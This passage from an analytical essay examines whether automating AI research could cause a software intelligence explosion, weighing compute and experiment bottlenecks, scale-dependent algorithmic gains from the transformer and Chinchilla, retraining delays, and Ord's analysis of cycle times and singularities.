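The result depends on efficiency improving equally for running automated researchers and for running their experiments. Many software gains reduce the compute needed to run finished models but not the compute needed to train test models. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per researcher, and σ is below 1, experiments limit the rate of progress.

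It also assumes that a test of fixed capability stays useful. A sceptic can answer that a company needs tests on models close to its current best, and that the compute these tests need doesn't fall. Better methods let the company train a stronger frontier model with the same chips, and the experiments then have to use models close to that one. Whitfill and Wu's second version works this way, so efficiency cancels out. The company could instead stop making its best model stronger and use all the efficiency gains to run tests with less compute. That would produce Ord's "efficiency explosion", at least until the company used the extra copies for something else.

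One of Davidson's two answers to the sceptic is historical. Over the decade to 2025, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against staff and experiments being near-perfect complements, because if they were, no increase in staff could have made up for the missing experiments.

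The years since then are a weaker test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments near the scale of the final run have therefore probably become easier to afford, so one would expect fast progress in this period whether or not such experiments are the bottleneck.

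Davidson also answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility as a multiplier. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, the same compute is enough for a thousand times as many. A constant multiplier doesn't change their estimate or the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but a multiplier that kept growing would, as it might if AI's advantage at extrapolating over the humans it replaced kept increasing.

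Some evidence suggests that useful experiments have been small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, which supports Davidson's view. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If automated researchers compressed five years of progress into one and the same trend held, requirements would rise 32-fold in that year while the number of chips stayed the same.

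The trend may overstate the need, since researchers with a growing budget will run larger tests because they can. But the catalogue also tends to understate the need, because it contains only ideas that worked, and a company also has to use compute to test the ones that fail. Some methods may show no benefit in small runs, which matters for final training runs as well as for experiments.

The benefit of choosing better experiments is harder to judge. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Economic estimates of σ miss this effect because they count workers without measuring their skill. But the survey answers are only guesses about human researchers, and GPT-5.5 showed no such skill at choosing experiments in METR's NanoGPT experiment, where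 it mostly adjusted settings. An automated researcher like that would run short of compute sooner than a human, because it would need more tests for each discovery.

Davidson also points to work that needs little experiment compute, such as improving the tools and prompts for an already trained model, or having models produce training data for their successors. In the production function, the scarcest input limits research, but he thinks of research more as a set of alternative routes, only one of which has to be open. Generating data looks less promising as a way to save compute than he suggests, because testing whether the data help usually requires training a model on them. Tools and prompts take less compute to test, but it isn't known how much they could improve a model without better training.

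### Is today's position on the curve special?

The remaining replies concern economists' estimates, which come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms gradually reorganise to use whatever is abundant. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That is speculative, and finding a way to do research with fewer experiments may itself take many experiments. The point about extrapolation is sound, but it is a reason to be less certain about σ, not to expect a higher value.

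Davidson puts more weight on the implied ceilings. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress six times faster than today. He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts ceilings below 30, because such researchers could improve experiments, stop failing runs early and optimise code. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic can disagree.

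A commenter on the essay objected to the way both sides used the model. The ceiling is measured from today's position, so calculating it requires an assumption about how much labour and compute each limit research now. The commenter imagined a company with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Someone there could make the same calculation and conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up progress only about fourfold. But real companies, with human staff, already make progress much more than four times as fast as this one would.

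The assumption enters the formula through the weight a. With σ at 0.71, equal weights give a maximum speed-up of 5.7. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's accounting, the maximum is 2.8. With a weight of one quarter, it is 32. The choice of weight can therefore alter the maximum speed-up more than tenfold, even with σ fixed.

In reply, Davidson defended his equal weights by arguing that companies pay enormous salaries for the best researchers and that those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either input must still be worth something. This is a reasonable check, and it rules out the imaginary company as a description of the real ones, but it is consistent with a weight of one quarter as well as one of two thirds.

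The commenter's second argument was historical. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four, and companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on chips. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the only bottleneck, extra chips should have become nearly worthless, and the share spent on them should have fallen. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low σ between labour and raw compute. He pointed out that it has much less force if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less. Companies would then have had to buy more chips every year just to run the same number of these experiments.

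The historical arguments thus lead back to the same disagreement as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. A σ well below 1 is hard to reconcile with the field's history for raw compute, but it remains possible for near-frontier experiments. Even then, the decade of steady progress makes a σ of zero unlikely.

Davidson's best guess in the Forethought essay is a σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range the bottleneck is mild at first and severe later. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 6 to 10, while a millionfold increase multiplies it by 24 if σ is 0.83 and by 1,000 if σ is 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow at least a hundred-thousandfold in under a year without new hardware.

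Even with a ceiling, automation could have important and harmful effects. At six times today's speed, a year's worth of software progress would take two months. But the speed-up would not sustain itself. Once research effort reached the ceiling, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find, and adding more automated researchers would not prevent this.

### Buying more chips

More capable AI earns a company more money, which it can spend on more chips. In the production function, if labour and compute both grow a hundredfold, research effort also grows a hundredfold, whatever the value of σ.

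Automation also gives companies more reason to buy compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles researchers' productivity, progress speeds up by about 46 percent, and each additional chip adds about 46 percent more to the rate of progress than it would have before. If the company then doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast as at the start.

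AI companies are already spending heavily on compute. Compute costs took 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026. These totals include the compute that serves customers, so research compute may not have grown at the same rate.

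This growth also makes the current pace of research a poor guide to how fast research would go with a fixed stock of chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic was adding compute throughout that period.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models hardware purchases as part of a larger system. Research in one sector, such as software, raises the productivity of research in others, such as chip design. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software research does not have to overcome them alone. In a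 simple simulation calibrated to recent trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

Six years is fast for an economy but slow for software, because a company can use a better training method on its existing chips as soon as engineers install it. But to pay for more experiments with revenue from a better model, the company has to sell the model, collect the money or persuade investors to advance it, order chips, and wait for suppliers to make them and for builders to finish a data centre with enough power.

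For a few years, a leading company can increase its compute faster than the chip industry grows by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so there is room for this. Once the share stops growing, the company's compute can grow only as fast as total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Bostrom's remark that twice the funding buys twice the computers holds for a single project in a large market, but not for an industry that already buys most of what factories can make.

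If experiments are a hard bottleneck, compute growth would eventually determine the rate of software progress. In the Jones equation, the logarithm of efficiency then grows r times as fast as the logarithm of experiment compute. With r at 1 and compute tripling each year, efficiency would also triple each year, about the rate Ho and colleagues measured when humans did the research. Automation would bring a one-time jump, and progress would then settle back towards its old speed unless chip production accelerated, which is why automation outside software matters in the simulation.

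An explosion of this kind could still happen, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion. It would depend on customers, chip factories, power stations and the people who build them, so a government or supplier could slow it by restricting access to new chips. This would do little to stop a loop that ran on the chips a company already had.

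## Do better algorithms pay off only with more training compute?

Some improvements in method save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, a pattern usually called scale-dependent algorithmic progress. A company with enough compute to test its ideas may therefore still gain little from them if its stock of chips is fixed. If most software progress is of this kind, companies have been getting it partly because their training runs kept growing. The reply to the scaling-law argument treats better software and more compute as two separate ways to improve AI, but the gains from better software would then depend partly on having more compute.

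Most yearly estimates of efficiency gains don't account for the possibility that better algorithms pay off only with more training compute. In the Rosetta Stone study, a better method raises the line of capability against compute without changing its slope, so it saves the same share of compute in a run of any size. Ho and colleagues point out in an appendix that a method that made the line steeper would save a larger share in larger runs.

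### LSTMs and transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the discoveries behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components mattered little. The modern way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 5 percent. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range.

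The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token after another, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach's group compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine. Removing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

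Including published estimates for three changes they did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) raises the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is still about 290 times larger.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers ranging from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the largest transformers. They included a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to earlier versions. For each family, they fitted a power law to the excess loss, the part above the irreducible floor. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

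| Network | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times as much |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times as much |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much |

The transformer changed the exponent of the scaling law, contrary to Ord's objection that better algorithms lower only the constant in front. Later changes to the transformer's components hardly affected the exponent, so the scaling curves for the retro and modern transformers are almost parallel.

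The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its curve is steeper. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The second scale-dependent improvement is the switch from the 2020 advice on dividing a compute budget between parameters and training text to the 2022 Chinchilla advice. Gundlach's group calculated how much compute this saves from the published formulas. The saving is small within the range that the 2020 study tested and grows with scale, to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations and, by the same formula, about 18-fold at 10^24.

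They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, which better data or many small improvements might explain.

### How one discovery can look like steady progress

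A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The small-scale figure matches the 76-fold total, which is 1.5-fold a year over 11 years, and is close to the 1.57-fold a year in the small-scale experiment on old and new training data.

Growing compute can make a single discovery look like continuing progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then increase scale without changing their algorithms again. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress would show an extra tenfold improvement over those years.

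The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's group considers a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to plain transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results to compare algorithmic efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in training compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so later methods improved efficiency very little at that scale.

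The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence on how much they do. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, and the transformer's advantage does widen within the range that Gundlach's group tested. The large totals are less certain because they depend on extrapolation. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach's group changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding performance at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no experiments on data.

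### Two models of capability

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show what scale dependence would mean for self-improvement. Capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. In the first model the two simply multiply:

C = A × T

Better algorithms always help here, however much compute there is. The second model is an extreme case of scale dependence:

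C = min(A, T) × T

The function min(A, T) takes the smaller of the two values. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, because after that there is too little compute to use them. The table shows both models with training compute fixed at 100.

| Efficiency A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

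The first tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold in both models, but the second adds nothing in the min model. If the company later increases its training compute to 1,000, capability in that model rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, because the company can then use algorithms it found earlier.

In this second world, the standard measure of algorithmic efficiency would be misleading. It divides capability by compute, and once A has passed T, the result equals T. If training runs then grew fourfold a year, analysts would report fourfold algorithmic progress every year, even if all research had stopped.

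The third factor in the three-factor condition for acceleration, s, can be taken from a scaling law only if efficiency and compute are interchangeable. They are not interchangeable in the min model, where s falls to zero when A passes T, while the response to compute doubles from 1 to 2. A scaling law would measure only the response to compute, so it would not show that s had fallen to zero. With s at zero, better training methods cannot make models more capable, whatever the returns to research. Running more copies could still produce acceleration, because that depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run.

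Gundlach's curves are much less extreme. A company that switches from an LSTM to a transformer immediately gets the full saving available at its current amount of compute. If its compute stays fixed, that saving doesn't grow, so progress would come in separate jumps, one for each discovery.

This affects estimates of r, the returns to software research. If research effort triples each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 2.5-fold annual efficiency growth gives an r of 0.83, and 1.5-fold growth gives 0.37. Neither rate quite fits a leading company whose chips stopped increasing, because the 2.5-fold rate includes gains that came from growing training runs, and the 1.5-fold rate is for runs millions of times smaller than the company's own. Nobody has observed a decade of research with training runs fixed at frontier size, which is the history needed to estimate r for such a company.

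Ho thinks that scale dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had believed, though not impossible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at roughly 15 percent.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether the leading companies are close to the point where better algorithms stop helping. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data, while improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, in cheaper models, and predicts that frontier progress will slow if it has to rely on better methods.

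Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that better methods still raise capability a good deal without much larger training runs. Ho thinks better data explains this kind of progress more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale do.

### Which advances need scale

Henry Josephson was a research manager at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, when he wrote *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI. He calls an advance compute-independent if it already helps at small scale, and compute-dependent if it helps only in large training runs and does little, or even harm, at small scale.

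Josephson's main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, which he credits with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale. Multi-query attention is a smaller example. It reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, which hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019 but became important as models grew. Layer normalization is compute-independent, since it sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative savings.

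Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, including Josephson, reported the experiment behind the essay in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They added one method at a time to scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared the number of training steps needed to reach the same loss. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
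|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic with less moving of data) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

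These results support only part of the argument. The two compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but neither improved on the baseline, so the claim that they help at large scale depends on other studies. The experiment did not include the transformer or mixture-of-experts, the two advances with the largest estimated savings. It also stopped each run after 50,000 steps, whereas training the full-size model to convergence takes about 600,000.

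The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes tested, this may be partly noise. If it is a trend, these methods also depend on scale, but they help less as models grow and would contribute little at the frontier.

Researchers also disagree about whether the savings from individual methods depend on compute. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach's group counted it as a constant twofold saving in compute. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent and put the saving at 7- to 11-fold. Forethought cites two later studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute, reaching an estimated sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at only 10^20 in the other. If those studies are right, Gundlach's 88 percent understates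 how much of the progress depended on scale.

DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after a much shorter training run. Its final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million for Llama on the more powerful H100. Josephson takes this as evidence that progress can continue under limits on hardware, but he adds that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used, including mixture-of-experts, work best at scale. So a company that can't get more chips could still make large gains from compute-dependent methods, provided it already has a lot of compute.

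He accepts that smaller experiments can identify such methods, but argues that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI can find more compute-dependent advances. These are rare, and nearly all the examples his team found were the transformer and its derivatives.

### If researchers knew that compute would stay fixed

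Cunningham and colleagues offer a reply to their own min model. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. A company that expects ten times the compute in two years has good reason to look for methods that will work well then, and little reason to perfect a small run it will soon abandon. A company that knew its compute would stay fixed would look for other methods, and so would an AI trying to improve itself on the chips it has. Economists call this directed technical change. If the reply is right, slow progress at small scale in the past is weak evidence of what a determined search at that scale would find.

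Cunningham and colleagues support this idea with a thought experiment. They imagine a world where researchers already know which designs would lead to superintelligence and lack only the compute to run them. One explanation for why we don't live in that world is that designs that need far more compute than anyone has are worth little to the people who might look for them, and nobody could check that they worked.

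The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence for the reply, because its contributors do work towards a small, fixed target. They cut the training time roughly thirtyfold in under two years, whereas at Gundlach's small-scale rate, efficiency would only have about doubled. The comparison makes the speedrun look somewhat better than it should, because contributors started from a recipe that nobody had tuned for speed, could borrow ideas from years of published research, and got some of their gains from using the chips better.

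*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a later model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. Deducting a sixfold fall in hardware costs leaves about a hundredfold gain over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. By the essay's guess, better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5, and better use of hardware 2.5. Both models are transformers, so none of the gain comes from the switch away from LSTMs.

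Ho is more doubtful, and thinks methods that greatly improve performance at the same training compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. Directed research might still find some, because the leading companies have had little reason to look. But university groups and companies with few chips have worked under tight limits for years, and apart from savings that came from data, they have not produced a steady series of large ones. Some of the gains available on fixed hardware are also limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time.

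Better data might avoid the problem, but its benefits may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. Reinforcement learning environments may behave differently, but there is much less evidence about them.

The history could also be a reason to expect faster progress. In an earlier version of MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes accounted for 91 percent of the gains. One reader of a summary of that version concluded that a software-only explosion was unlikely or would be slow. Another drew the opposite conclusion, since nobody knows what a third such change would do. Forethought similarly argues that if each level of compute makes new algorithms worth finding, past progress at lower levels is a poor guide, and an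 explosion that began with much larger training runs might have many more algorithms to discover.

The possibility of finding a design with a steeper scaling curve deserves some weight, because such a design would improve performance immediately on today's chips. But two discoveries in about a decade are too few to estimate a rate, and an intelligence explosion requires a long series of such changes, each arriving sooner than the last.

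### Experiments that could decide it

The most direct test would be to train models at several scales using methods from different years, then compare the curves. If newer methods save the same share of compute at every scale, the multiplicative model is good enough and s can be taken from a scaling law. If the curves spread apart as compute grows, some of the measured progress came from scaling. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of this kind. The companies may already have much of the data.

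The comparison should focus on methods found after 2017, because most of the scale dependence that Gundlach's group measured comes from a single change of architecture, and an automated researcher would start from today's transformers. The retro and modern transformers have nearly parallel curves, which suggests that later changes did not depend much on scale, but the largest of those models had only 29 million parameters. Ho would like to see similar experiments in much larger runs that also include the effects of data and later training.

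Testing the reply from directed research requires a different experiment, since comparing old methods shows only what researchers found while compute was growing. A company could give one group of researchers, human or automated, a fixed training budget for a year or two, and give a similar group a growing one. If the first group's methods kept improving at a steady rate, the min model would look like a much weaker objection. The NanoGPT speedrun is an informal version of the fixed-budget half of this experiment, but it is too small to provide much evidence about frontier models.

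Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress, but it will be the hardest part to test. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, because training can reinforce successes only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models often fail every time. Testing this is hard because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long process in which every earlier choice affects the result, and because there is no agreed way to measure how well the skills a model learns carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

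## Does the time needed to train each new model limit the speed-up?

A company has to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and training a frontier model can take months. Automated researchers might find ten better methods in a week and still be no more capable until the next training run ends. This delay would remain even if they had enough compute for their experiments and their methods worked as well in large runs as in small ones.

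### Shorter runs or better models

A company can use more efficient training to save time. Suppose a run takes four months, and researchers find a method that needs a quarter of the compute. On the same chips, the company can then train an equally capable model in one month, a model with twice the effective compute in two months, or one with four times the effective compute in four months. In each case, the factor by which the run gets shorter times the factor by which effective compute grows equals four, the gain in efficiency.

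Eth and Davidson argue in their Forethought report that such splits could keep a software intelligence explosion going. In their example, runs last two months at first, and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The company makes its runs three times shorter and uses the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If every run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, all future runs together take

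first run ÷ (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, total training time is 20 months when each run is 10 percent shorter than the last, and 8 months when each is 25 percent shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But r has to stay above 1 while the runs keep getting shorter, and efficiency gains used to shorten training do not make the researchers better. Eth and Davidson leave open whether a company could manage both.

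### How long is the delay?

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that without any training delay, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. The total is then six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The delay matters most in the most explosive scenarios. In a very aggressive one, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the number of doublings needed rises from one to two.

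The Jones equation gives a larger penalty for retraining if research effort grows in step with a model's effective compute, because the doubling that the company uses for faster training makes later ideas harder to find without adding research effort. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the pace doubles after five doublings without retraining, matching Davidson's figure, but only after eight with retraining. By then, research effort has doubled seven times, which multiplies the pace by 2^4.2, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^3.2. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed by 60 percent rather than 20 percent. The pace still doubles eventually whenever λ is larger than β, so the threshold for r stays at 1.

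Both calculations assume that a run with half the operations takes half the time. A training run is a long series of updates to the network, and each has to wait for the one before it. If companies can't divide the work among their chips well enough to finish sooner, retraining could slow an explosion much more than the calculations suggest, as Forethought acknowledges.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which automation arrives suddenly. The AI has just finished a 100-day training run, and training methods are doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. In one version, every improvement takes effect at once. In the other, the company uses half its compute to look for better methods and half to keep training the AI. After 60 days the methods are four times as efficient, but the total effective compute used to train the AI has grown by only 60 percent,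 because the extra training adds little to the 100 days already done.

The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless companies have already cut their runs to about a month, or can make large improvements without retraining. His first calculation gave a shorter delay because he assumed that companies would gradually shorten their runs as progress sped up. The delay could be even longer if every model had to start from scratch, since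 the AI in the spreadsheet keeps all its earlier training.

### Would companies shorten their runs?

Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 models that training time for frontier language models has grown longer by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, recent large runs have taken up to 90 days.

But companies choose how long to train, and faster progress would change the best choice. A developer who starts a run today is stuck with today's methods, while one who waits can use better methods but has less time left before the planned release. If T is the length of the run and g is the growth rate of efficiency, the effective compute of a model due on a fixed date is proportional to

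T × e^(−g·T)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of software and hardware. If software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length is about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing.

If software efficiency doubled every month on fixed chips, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, the same formula would give a run of 44 days. A company that waited eight weeks and then trained for 44 days would get almost 60 percent more effective compute than one that immediately started a 100-day run with the methods it had. Long runs today are therefore weak evidence that runs would stay long during an explosion. But the formula only describes how long a company would want to train, and the updates in a training run may not fit into that time.

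### Improvements that take effect sooner

Companies can also improve a model without training a new one. They can write better prompts and tools, and build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, act and check its work. They can quantize the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs with less compute. This lowers running costs almost immediately, so part of the feedback loop in which extra copies speed up AI research avoids the training delay.

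These gains can be large. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this sort, including fine-tuning (short further training of a finished model), often raised performance in particular areas as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and occasionally by about a hundred. They also cite an informal 2024 estimate by Anthropic that all such improvements together were equivalent to tripling training compute every year, about as much as better training algorithms contributed.

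Improvements to scaffolding probably could not sustain an intelligence explosion on their own. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding. Each cycle might take only seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better scaffolding can help a model use its abilities more effectively, but after that, further gains require a better model.

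Further training of an existing model, such as with reinforcement learning, is more promising because it changes the model itself without repeating months of pretraining. But reinforcement learning runs have grown longer as developers have come to rely on them. If most of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, the length of those runs becomes the main delay.

### Why cycles of fixed length rule out infinite growth

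In Davidson's spreadsheet, efficiency can become infinite on a definite date because every day of training immediately makes the AI a little better. Real improvements arrive in steps, and Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this changes what kind of growth is possible. He uses the term "generation time" for the time between one improvement in AI and the next improvement it makes possible.

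If every cycle takes 90 days, an AI company completes about four a year. Each cycle can add an enormous but finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

Now suppose that each cycle takes half as long as the one before:

90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 180 days

Infinitely many cycles would fit into 180 days. If capability grew without limit over those cycles, it would pass every finite level by day 180, which would be a singularity. Ord proves that a process made of such cycles has a singularity only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the cycles accumulate.

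If each training cycle takes half as long as the one before, adding just one unit of capability per cycle is enough for capability to grow without limit in a finite time. This can't happen if cycle times shrink towards zero too slowly, however large the gain from each cycle. For example, if the first cycle lasts 90 days and the nth lasts 90/n days (90, 45, 30, 22.5 and so on), the total time eventually exceeds any number of days.

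If the cycle time halved 19 times, the twentieth cycle would last about 15 seconds. It is hard to imagine an AI finding an improvement, testing it, training a successor and putting it to work in that time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Producing suitable training data may also take time, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this too would slow an explosion without stopping it.

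### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the Jones equation with full automation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If capability squares in every period, instead of doubling as it would in exponential growth, it grows double exponentially. Each period then multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, but capability remains finite at every date.

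The table compares both with a hyperbolic curve, 12 ÷ (6 − t), which has a singularity at t = 6.

| Period t | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 6 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | 12 |
| 6 | 128 | 18 billion billion | infinite |

The curve with the singularity is by far the lowest of the three for most of the period. Ruling out a singularity is therefore weak evidence about how much AI could improve in the next few years.

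With continuous feedback, this intermediate kind of growth requires an unusual equation, such as a rate of increase proportional to A × log A. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred that form in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. With cycles of fixed length, however, the same kind of growth occurs whenever the gain per cycle rises more than proportionally with capability.

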